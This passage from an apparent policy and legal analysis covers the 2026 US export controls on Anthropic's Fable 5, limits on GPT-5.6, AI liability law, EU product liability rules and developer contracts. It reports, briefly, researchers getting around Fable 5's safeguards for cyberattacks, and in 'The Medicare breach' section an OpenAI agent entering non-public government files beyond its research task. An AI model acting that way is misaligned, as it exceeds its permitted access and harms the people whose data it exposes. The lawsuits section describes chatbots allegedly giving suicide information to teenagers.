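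Other laws would not have been an easy substitute. The Biden administration had created a control category for model weights, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded the rule in May 2025. Sanctions law covers some cloud services, but Congress has barred the president from using it to restrict "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

### The disputed security finding

The government acted after researchers at Amazon reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

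David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side. He said a trusted partner had shown that people could misuse Fable for cyberattacks, and officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused, and the government turned to export controls as a last resort. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, also mentions a report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

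Anthropic said that the weakness was narrow and had exposed only minor, previously known software flaws. It argued that the government would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if it applied the same standard to everyone. The company added in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including some from competitors, could produce the same results.

Anthropic's account of the size of the danger is more convincing, because the company named the models it had compared and the government published no evidence. But Anthropic ran those comparisons itself and had a lot of money at stake. If Anthropic was right, a foreign intelligence service could have used another model, so removing Fable achieved little. R Street stresses that Commerce put no similar restrictions on the models Anthropic named.

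If Anthropic refused to fix a known weakness, that could be a good reason for an emergency power, even if nobody had been hurt. California's DMV also acted immediately against Waymo, but it did so under a published standard, and Waymo had a right to a prompt hearing, while Anthropic had no comparable right.

Some observers suspected retaliation. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. A California judge called that designation "unlawful retaliation" in August (Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in September, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*, and Anthropic has asked it to reconsider.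 Those cases concern military purchasing, and neither ruling establishes why Commerce acted in June.

### Who bore the cost of the outage

Anthropic lost sales of its newest models while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its customers lost access without warning, and most had no connection to the security concern. Britain's AI Security Institute was testing the models when it lost access, so the order interrupted an allied government's safety research.

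If the triage vendor had built its tool on Fable 5, the hospital could have lost the tool on a Friday night. The vendor might have found another model within hours, but would then have had to work out whether the switch needed a new FDA clearance. A hospital that had reorganised its emergency department around the tool would have needed nurses who could still rank patients without it.

One customer, a San Jose company called Legion LegalTech that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on June 23. Its software team included Canadians working from Canada, who could not have used the models even if Anthropic had kept them available to Americans. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic did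 not join the case.

MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claims a contractual right to use Fable and argues that Commerce exceeded its powers under the export statute. Legion also argues that Fable is informational material. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export law from the statute that people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies. A claimant therefore has to show something more serious than poor reasoning, such as that Commerce had no power to issue the order.

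No ruling has been publicly reported. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so the government can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. That argument failed in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), where the Supreme Court let a man continue his challenge to the No Fly List after the government had taken him off it, because officials had not shown that they would not put him back. Legion could point out that Lutnick expressly kept the option of revisiting the decision on Anthropic.

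### How the controls ended

On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to change the list "at any time".

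Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also rejects harmless requests from programmers more often, so some of the disruption to customers continued after the outage ended.

Anthropic had also promised the government that it would look for security risks, work with officials on standards for current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Frenkel and Swanson. If Anthropic breaks those commitments or circumstances change, Commerce may reconsider. These terms look much like licence conditions, and they are harder to drop than the promises in Anthropic's own safety policy because the government can respond by bringing back the controls.

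But unlike a licence, they are largely hidden from the public. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the June 30 letter contains no criteria for reimposing controls and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal. It also gives Anthropic's customers no direct protection. In September, Lutnick said the administration trusted Anthropic again because "They've done what we asked" (Axios' *Lutnick* (2026)). Other companies can learn little from that statement about how to avoid the same treatment.

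### The limits on GPT-5.6

While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and released the model to about 20 partners on June 26. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

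Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, but the company also objected to making this kind of process "the long-term default". Tom's Hardware cites sources who said Lutnick had called Altman to warn against releasing the model without approval.

The limits ended in early July. A White House official then denied that the government had cleared the model, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). A week earlier, Lutnick had said that the Commerce Department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026)).

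The official was right about the law, since no statute obliged OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic receive an order after reportedly refusing a request, and it could reasonably expect a similar order if it refused too. An order against OpenAI might not have survived in court, but a company about to launch a product cannot easily wait months for a ruling. The request therefore probably owed much of its force to the order against Anthropic.

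### The unpublished August framework

The administration finished the voluntary testing framework by its August deadline. On August 4, officials discussed it with more than ten technology companies but did not publish it. The NSA's threshold for a covered model is classified.

According to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), the framework covers leading American models but exempts open-weight ones, which anyone can download. The exempted models were less capable than the best closed ones, but their releases are the hardest for a government to reverse. Commerce could force Anthropic to switch off Fable because the model ran on servers that Anthropic controlled or rented. It could not have recalled copies that people had downloaded to their own computers.

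In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that they argued secrecy helps the biggest laboratories, because officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. A small developer cannot prepare for a test whose terms it has never seen. There are good reasons to keep some test questions secret, but they do not apply to deadlines, the treatment of confidential data or how a developer can dispute a result.

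Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, considers the framework soft compliance because a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. Her comments appear in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article from the Chinese news outlet Yicai (高, 2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that voluntary frameworks tend to become standards of care when most of an industry joins. If that happens, a developer that skipped the government's tests might have to explain why to a jury after an accident. This would give developers some financial reason to comply, though a claimant would have trouble relying on terms that the public cannot read.

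### The five questions for orders and requests

Anthropic had to obey the June 12 letter as soon as it arrived, without published criteria, a hearing or a settled answer on whether the letter was lawful. A company that ignores such an order because it believes the order is invalid risks prosecution if a court later disagrees. OpenAI was free to refuse the request about GPT-5.6 but complied. Both companies restricted their models, so a restriction alone does not show whether the company was ordered to make it.

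The government can therefore stop at least some releases without a licensing law, but export law is a poor substitute for one because it governs foreigners' access to technology. It offers no clear way to stop a company from selling a dangerous model to Americans. Commerce stopped Fable's sale to Americans only because Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign. A developer that checked every user's nationality could have kept the model on sale in the United States. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute, and some bills in Congress would create such a power.

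| Question | Commerce's June 12 letter | Request about GPT-5.6 | August testing framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the activity unlawful without a yes? | Yes, for foreign nationals' access, if the letter was valid | No | No |
| Who decides, on whose evidence? | The Commerce Secretary, on evidence the government has not published | OpenAI, after hearing officials' concerns | The NSA decides which models qualify, using classified tests; the developer decides on release |
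| Can the yes be conditioned or withdrawn? | Yes, and Commerce reserved the right to revisit its decision | Officials can change what they ask for | The terms are not public |
| What sanction follows a breach, and who may seek it? | Fines or prison, by the federal government | None, though an order may follow | None under the June order |
| Who pays for harm, and does the permission change that? | Anthropic and its customers bore the outage; lifting the controls bars no injury claim | OpenAI and its customers bore the delay; complying bars no injury claim | The June order bars no injury claim; taking part may help show reasonable care |

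## Working out who pays for harm

A company can owe damages for an AI system it released without permission, and having permission seldom protects it from liability. The main American exception relevant to the triage case is premarket approval, which would probably leave the $10 million loss with the hospital, the patient or both. A patient in the EU will have an easier claim against the vendor once new product liability rules start to apply on December 9, 2026. American law on chatbots is less clear, partly because the best-known case settled before trial.

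### Seven steps

A lawyer would usually take the steps below in order, because a claim that fails at any step ends there. Suppose $6 million of the patient's loss is for medical care and lost earnings, and $4 million is for pain and suffering.

| Step | In the triage case |
|---|---|
| Harm | A bodily injury worth $10 million |
| Possible defendants | The developer, the vendor, the hospital and perhaps individual staff |
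| Duty | The hospital clearly owes its patient reasonable care, and the vendor probably does; the developer has the most room to argue |
| Breach or defect | Careless conduct (negligence) or an unsafe product (strict liability) |
| Causation | Whether a flag would have brought earlier treatment, and whether that would have prevented the injury |
| Defences | Preemption, the patient's own carelessness or a claim filed too late |
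| Ability to pay | Each defendant's insurance and assets |

Working out who pays starts with the kind of harm, because that determines which laws apply. Courts readily compensate bodily injury but often refuse to do so for purely financial loss. If the tool had injured nobody and only cost the hospital overtime pay, the hospital would mostly have to rely on its contract with the vendor.

Causation can be the hardest step for someone who was already ill. The patient normally has to prove that earlier treatment would more likely than not have prevented the injury. If it would have worked only 40% of the time, the patient gets nothing. Some states instead compensate a patient for the lost chance:

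40% × $10 million = $4 million

The highest court in Massachusetts adopted this approach in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), after a doctor failed to diagnose a man's stomach cancer. The court limited the rule to medical malpractice, so the rule would help a patient more against the hospital than against the vendor.

If several defendants are liable, some states make each pay only its own share of the blame, while others let the patient collect everything from any one of them. In August 2025 a Florida jury divided the blame for a crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. The jury assigned 67% to the driver and 33% to Tesla, valued the victims' losses at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla owed about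 $243 million, its share of the losses plus the punitive damages, and said it would appeal. No federal agency had to approve the software before sale. A triage vendor could likewise owe damages even if a nurse should have caught the mistake.

### What a licence changes in court

A company must meet the same standard of care whether or not it needed a licence. A licence ends a claim only where the law gives it that effect. Under *Riegel*, premarket approval of a medical device bars most design and warning claims, but approval of a brand-name drug did not have that effect in *Wyeth*. Otherwise, the jury weighs the licence as evidence.

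Saparning proposes a certificate for each deployment of a high-risk AI system, and argues that it would give the operator documentary proof of due diligence. The certificate would help a hospital show that it had checked the tool before using it. But courts usually treat compliance with safety rules as a minimum, and a certificate would do little to protect a hospital that ignored nurses' later reports that the tool was missing patients. It would also be a weak defence against strict liability, which doesn't depend on whether the company took care.

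### What published documents can prove

If the developer's system card reported that the model had missed 8% of urgent cases in a medical test, the developer could hardly argue that a missed emergency was unforeseeable. The patient could show the card to the jury, because American rules of evidence let a claimant use a defendant's own statements against it. To use the card in its own favour, the developer would normally have to call a witness who could answer questions about the tests.

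A candid card can still help the developer. If the developer warned vendors in the card not to use the model for triage without their own clinical tests, a vendor that skipped those tests would look careless, and the jury might shift blame from the developer to the vendor.

OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* in a Georgia court in May 2025, partly because it had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that someone had accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The judge also found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless. However, Walters had suffered no loss, and the journalist had quickly established that the story was false, which would be harder for a nurse with seconds to act on an AI's advice.

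Breaking its own safety framework can suggest that a developer was careless. If the developer had promised to repeat its medical tests after every update and didn't, the patient could argue that the developer itself considered the tests necessary. The patient would still have to show that skipping the test led to the injury, and that argument would fail if the model would have passed. A developer that ran every promised test can offer this as evidence of care, but the jury may decide that it promised too little, just as the tugboat owner was held liable despite following industry custom.

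American courts generally do not let a claimant use a later warning or safeguard to prove that the earlier product was defective or its maker careless. This helps developers, who sometimes worry that fixing a model after a patient is harmed would count as admitting fault.

### Breaking a law and breaking a policy

In many American states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence, or at least creates a presumption of it, if the law was meant to protect the kind of person who was harmed from the kind of harm they suffered. This limit comes from cases like *Gorris v. Scott* (1874). An English shipowner ignored a rule requiring pens for animals on deck, and a storm washed the sheep he was carrying overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the sheep's owner lost the case because the rule was meant to stop the spread of disease.

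The triage patient would have the same problem with California's SB 53. Even if the developer had broken that law, it aims to prevent catastrophic harm, not a missed diagnosis in one patient. FDA rules fit much better, because if the vendor needed clearance and sold the tool without it, the patient could argue that the law existed to protect people in this position. Courts disagree about whether to allow that argument, because Congress left enforcement of the federal statute to the government.

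A company's own policy carries less weight. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a shopper had slipped on a puddle at an Indiana store, and the trial judge told jurors that Wal-Mart's safety manual tended to show what the company considered ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court overturned the verdict because a company may set itself a higher standard than the law requires, and treating that standard as the legal one would discourage it from doing so. This reasoning answers part of the worry that liability makes developers promise less, and answers it well, but not every state follows Indiana, and jurors may still hold a broken promise against a company.

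Under SB 53, a large developer violates state law if it fails to follow its own framework. Someone injured in a catastrophe that the framework should have prevented could argue that breaking this promise counts as breaking a safety law. The developer would reply that only the Attorney General can enforce the statute. No court is known to have decided the question.

### The chatbot lawsuits

The leading American ruling comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the app posed as a real person and a lover, and that its design was unsafe for children.

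In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue. She was deciding only whether Garcia's allegations, if true, could support a lawsuit.

- **Product.** According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions" within it.
- **Speech.** The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words. Courthouse News quotes Conway's answer that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She limited this to the early stage of the case and, as MTSU notes, let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' output.
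- **Duty.** She let the negligence claim proceed on the basis that releasing the app could create a foreseeable risk, which is enough for a duty of care in Florida.
- **Google.** She also allowed claims over Google's alleged role in developing the technology, including one that treated Google as the maker of a component.

The last point matters to any developer whose model is built into someone else's product. The product ruling also seems to fit the triage patient's case, because a failure to flag someone looks more like a malfunction than an idea. Bad medical advice from a chatbot is harder to classify as one or the other.

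The case ended before anyone could test these conclusions at trial or on appeal. A filing of January 7, 2026 shows that Garcia had reached an agreement with all the defendants, who also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The agreements were "in principle" at that stage (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). Conway's ruling may persuade other judges but does not bind them.

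*Raine v. OpenAI* raises similar questions in California. Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence. OpenAI denies causing his death. It says that he broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

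The Raines' amended complaint also compares versions of OpenAI's published rules for its models, and alleges that the company first told ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm and later told it not to end them. If a jury accepts that reading, the documents would show that OpenAI had considered the danger and chosen a weaker safeguard. OpenAI could answer that abruptly ending such a conversation might leave a person in distress with nobody to talk to.

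The Raine case has no reported verdict. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, from November 2026, describes families in a San Francisco court who are still finding out whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents claimants, filed three more lawsuits there in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

A developer's legal duty is most disputed when a user harms someone else. A woman is suing OpenAI in Florida over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. American law does not usually require people to prevent a stranger's crime, so the outcome may depend on what the conversations revealed and whether the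 chatbot made the attack more likely.

Two other lawsuits are closer to the triage case. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. The parents of a woman with epilepsy say ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their claim that it was effectively practising medicine without a licence. The parents are trying to use the missing licence as a reason for liability, but states wrote their medical licensing laws for people, and a court may not extend them to software.

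### The Medicare breach

An AI system can also cause harm by doing something nobody asked it to do. *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health portal in June 2026 during a health research task. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) identifies the portal as the Medicare Statistics Portal and reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. Medicare manages data on more than 27 million people (VicNews, *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?*, 2026), but that is not the number of victims, since the agent entered a statistics portal.

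The Australian government made the breach public in September, and Coker reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra.

OpenAI would struggle to avoid responsibility by arguing that the agent had exceeded its task. An employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee who was acting for their own purposes, but the injured person can then sue the employee. An agent cannot be sued because it is not a legal person, and it has no money to pay damages. A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) and ordered the airline to compensate a customer who got wrong information about fares from its chatbot. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

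Identifying a harm that the law compensates is the first step, and the harder one. The government could try to recover the cost of its investigation, but courts are cautious about compensating purely financial losses. Australians have been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy since June 2025, but only if the defendant acted intentionally or recklessly, so anyone whose personal data was in the files would have to show more than poor supervision by OpenAI. Hacking offences also generally require a person who meant to gain access.

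Each incident makes it harder for a developer to argue that the next one was unforeseeable. In their unfair competition lawsuit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow claimants cite the Medicare breach, an attempt to hack a university's digital library, and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The court order they seek may suit this kind of case better than damages, because it doesn't require any individual to prove a large loss.

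### The EU's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The original text covered only products launched after December 9, so products launched on that day would have fallen under neither the old rules nor the new ones. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

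The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, extend this to AI systems and software used over the internet, but not to mere information. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot developer may argue that a wrong answer is also just information. The triage vendor would have a weaker version of this argument, because its tool performs a function and the injury results from the tool's failure to perform it.

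A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, and the recitals give the example of a smoke alarm. This helps the triage patient, but one failure might not be enough to prove a defect, because even a good smoke alarm or triage tool may miss something. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The vendor also remains responsible if it designed a tool that could develop unexpected behaviour.

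Patients often cannot see how an AI system works. Once a patient presents a plausible case, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, in a form that is easy to understand, while protecting trade secrets. The patient still has to prove a defect, damage and causation, but can use several presumptions:

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The vendor failed to disclose evidence as required | The tool was defective |
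| The tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | The tool was defective |
| The tool obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The tool was defective |
| The tool was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of injury | The defect caused the injury |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

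The vendor can rebut any of these. The last one could matter most for AI, because the patient can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how the system works.

The vendor can also escape liability if complying with the law caused the defect, or if nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge of the time. It can usually argue that the defect arose after it sold the product, but not if the cause was a software update, or a missing safety update, within its control. The vendor cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the patient, and it owes the full amount even if a hospital nurse was also at fault.

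The directive lets people claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data files. The hospital cannot use it to recover its own losses. The directive also does not cover privacy violations, discrimination or purely financial losses, so an applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool cannot claim under it.

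In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped some of these people by making negligence claims easier to win, partly by letting courts presume a link between a defendant's breach of duty and the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so later that year. A patient who wants to show that a hospital used AI negligently still depends on national law.

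### Countries that have missed the deadline

Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by December 9, 2026, and several will be late. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith from about four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

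The lower house of Germany's parliament has since passed a law modernising product liability. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) listed the vote for October 8, and a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirms that the law passed that week. Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by December 4, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Januschewsky, who builds software, thinks the directive matters more to small software firms than the AI Act does. That is plausible, because most of the Act's heavy duties fall on high-risk systems, while any defective program that injures someone can lead to a claim under the directive.

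If Austria is late in putting the directive into national law, the delay could cost a patient money, because a directive binds governments and a patient generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. An Austrian court would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as it could. If that failed, the patient might be able to sue the Austrian state for missing the deadline, but that would mean a second difficult lawsuit.

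Some differences will remain even after every country has acted. Reed Smith reports that Finland will still not let companies defend themselves by arguing that science could not have revealed the defect, while Germany will keep that defence for most products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that may make it easier for patients to show that proof is too difficult.

### The $10 million loss, four ways

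To compare the rules, suppose the tool was defective, the hospital supervised it poorly, and a court would put 60% of the blame on the vendor and 40% on the hospital. Both can pay, and earlier treatment would probably have prevented the injury. In the American cases, each defendant pays only its own share, and the jury may assign blame to a company the patient cannot sue. The figures ignore legal costs.

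| The tool | Vendor pays | Hospital pays | Patient bears | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device with premarket approval | $0 | $4 million | $6 million | The vendor broke the terms of its approval, or state law makes the hospital pay for the whole injury |
| US device with 510(k) clearance | $6 million | $4 million | $0 | The hospital ignored instructions or a recall |
| US software that no agency reviewed | $6 million | $4 million | $0 | The vendor needed clearance, or a court decides that software is not a product |
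| Product under the new EU rules | $10 million at first; $6 million if it recovers the hospital's share | $0 at first; $4 million if the vendor recovers its share | $0 | The vendor sold the tool before December 9, 2026, or the country has not adopted the rules |

With premarket approval, the patient's compensation depends heavily on the state. The hospital could owe all $10 million if state law makes it responsible for the whole injury. California would make the hospital pay the full $6 million for care and lost earnings, but caps what a hospital owes for pain and suffering in a malpractice case at $470,000 for a non-fatal injury in a 2026 judgment. The hospital would then pay $6.47 million, and the patient would bear the other $3.53 million.

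The middle two rows are the same because neither 510(k) clearance nor the absence of review stops the patient from suing, but the evidence would differ. If the vendor had needed clearance and sold the tool without it, the jury might raise the vendor's share and also blame a hospital that never asked about clearance. If a court decided that the software was not a product, the patient would have to prove that the vendor was careless.

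The European figure assumes that the patient's losses are worth the same in Europe as in the United States. European countries set their own rules on damages for pain and suffering, and many of their courts award much less than American juries do. A public health insurer may also pay for the patient's care and then claim the money from the vendor. If the hospital bought the tool before the new rules applied, a later substantial modification could still bring it under them, because the law would then treat it as a new product. Replacing the underlying model might count as such a modification.

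None of these figures includes the developer. In the United States, its share would probably be small if its model card had warned against triage and the vendor used the model for triage anyway. It could be large if the developer had advertised the model's triage scores or changed the model without telling the vendor. Under the EU rules, the patient could claim the full amount from the developer if its model was a defective component that made the tool defective. The developer would have a defence if the fault lay in the vendor's design or instructions.

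Causation can matter more than all of this. If earlier treatment would have helped only 40% of similar patients, the patient would ordinarily receive no damages under any of the three American assumptions, unless the state compensates for a lost chance. An EU court might presume causation, but the vendor could use the 40% figure to rebut this.

The result also changes if the vendor is a start-up with only $2 million in insurance and assets. With 510(k) clearance or no review, the patient would collect that $2 million and the hospital's $4 million, but would bear the remaining $4 million despite winning the case. Whether the vendor had enough insurance would matter more to this patient than whether the FDA had cleared the tool.

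## Checking the insurance and the contracts

A hospital or an insurer can make a safety standard compulsory without a statute by refusing to deal with vendors that don't meet it. Under the largest developers' standard contracts, a company that builds a product on their models bears most of the loss if the product is faulty. In 2026, more insurers began to exclude generative AI from ordinary business policies. An injured patient can still sue, but the vendor may have neither the money nor the insurance to pay.

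### How a refusal can work like a rule

Many American hospitals require their doctors to carry malpractice insurance, even in states that do not. A doctor who cannot get cover keeps a medical licence but cannot practise at those hospitals. A hospital could likewise buy triage software only from a vendor that has passed an independent test and holds $10 million of insurance. The vendor's bank could set the same conditions for a loan, much as mortgage lenders require borrowers to insure the house.

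A company that is refused insurance can lose business as well. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes general liability and cyber insurance as practically a prerequisite for AI developers that sell to large businesses. If insurers required a safety test for that cover, a vendor that skipped the test would lose its biggest customers too. Construction companies already face a similar problem. The broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that an AI exclusion in a builder's policy can affect whether the builder complies with its contracts and qualifies to bid.

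This pressure works only if enough buyers insist on the same thing, since a vendor that one hospital turns away may sell to a less careful one. A hospital can also waive its own rule when it badly wants a product.

### What the developer's contract leaves with the vendor

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit what the triage vendor could recover from Anthropic if it built its tool on Claude. Anthropic provides the model "as is", does not warrant that its answers are accurate or fit for any purpose, and makes the vendor responsible for deciding whether they suit its use. Anthropic generally owes the vendor no more than the fees the vendor paid in the previous 12 months. If the vendor had paid $200,000 in that period and a court ordered it to pay the patient $6 million, it could recover at most $200,000 from Anthropic, or about 3%. It might recover nothing, because the terms also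 exclude indirect losses.

The contract also contains indemnities, which are promises to cover another company's liability to an outsider. Anthropic promises to cover the vendor against claims that the service or its output infringes intellectual property, such as a publisher's copyright, but makes no such promise about injuries. The vendor must cover Anthropic against claims related to use that breaks Anthropic's rules, and the 12-month cap does not apply to the vendor's promise.

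One of those rules applies to the triage tool, because Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists "setting triage or waitlist priority" as a high-risk use. A qualified person must meaningfully review the model's recommendation before anyone acts on it, and the patient must be told that AI was involved. If the hospital's nurses reviewed only the patients the tool flagged, Anthropic could argue that this broke the policy and that the vendor must reimburse Anthropic for anything it owes the patient. The vendor would therefore want a matching promise from the hospital. Anthropic's claim would be weaker if its own carelessness had contributed to the injury, because California courts usually read an indemnity as covering a company's own active negligence only if it clearly says so.

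OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, in a version from May 2025 that OpenAI may since have replaced, has a similar structure with some important differences.

| Clause | Anthropic's current terms | OpenAI's May 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | No promise of accuracy or fitness | The service will materially match its documentation, with no promise of accuracy |
| Cap on damages | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities | 12 months' payments, except for indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct |
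| What the developer indemnifies | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| What the vendor indemnifies | Claims related to its inputs, or to use that breaks the rules | Claims related to its content, to use that breaks the agreement, or to its own application |
| Audit | No customer right to audit in the main terms | A copy of independent security audit reports, once a year on request |

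OpenAI's indemnity is less favourable to the triage vendor because the patient's claim relates to the vendor's application even if the vendor and the hospital followed every rule. The audit reports would help the vendor judge OpenAI's security but not how well the model recognises an emergency.

Customers that handle American patients' records also need a separate agreement with OpenAI. A November 2024 version of OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum* requires the customer to test the service for accuracy and let only qualified staff use it for healthcare. It caps OpenAI's liability under the addendum at $1 million or three times the customer's annual payments, whichever is greater. OpenAI also writes that it does not intend the service to be used in a way that "constitutes a medical device". A vendor that built an FDA-cleared tool on the service would therefore be using it in a way OpenAI had disclaimed.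 OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) refers to a combined addendum, so the current terms may differ.

The vendor also risks losing access to the model. Anthropic can end the contract on 30 days' notice, which would be too short to switch models if the switch needed a new FDA clearance. Anthropic can also suspend access when the law prohibits it from providing the service, and owes nothing for the resulting losses. Under these terms, a vendor that lost Fable during the June shutdown could not have recovered its losses from Anthropic.

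A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms. A hospital buying the triage tool could ask the vendor for notice of every model change, access to test results, an indemnity against patients' claims and proof of insurance.

These contracts usually cannot remove the patient's own claim, because the patient never agreed to them. If a court finds the developer partly responsible, the developer must pay the patient and then try to recover the money from the vendor. A vendor with only $2 million may be unable to honour its promise, leaving the developer to bear its own share. Even between companies, a contract cannot cap damages for wilful injury in California, as the state's highest court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025).

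### AI exclusions in ordinary policies

Most business insurance policies were written before generative AI became common and do not mention it. Insurers call this "silent AI". Trout notes that courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, so the omission can help a company that claims for an AI-related loss.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions that remove this ambiguity. The broadest, form CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (a category that includes defamation) arising from generative AI from a company's general liability cover (Lyons, *Arising Out of AI?*, 2026). A narrower form, CG 40 48, excludes only personal and advertising injury (ISO, *Exclusion*, 2025).

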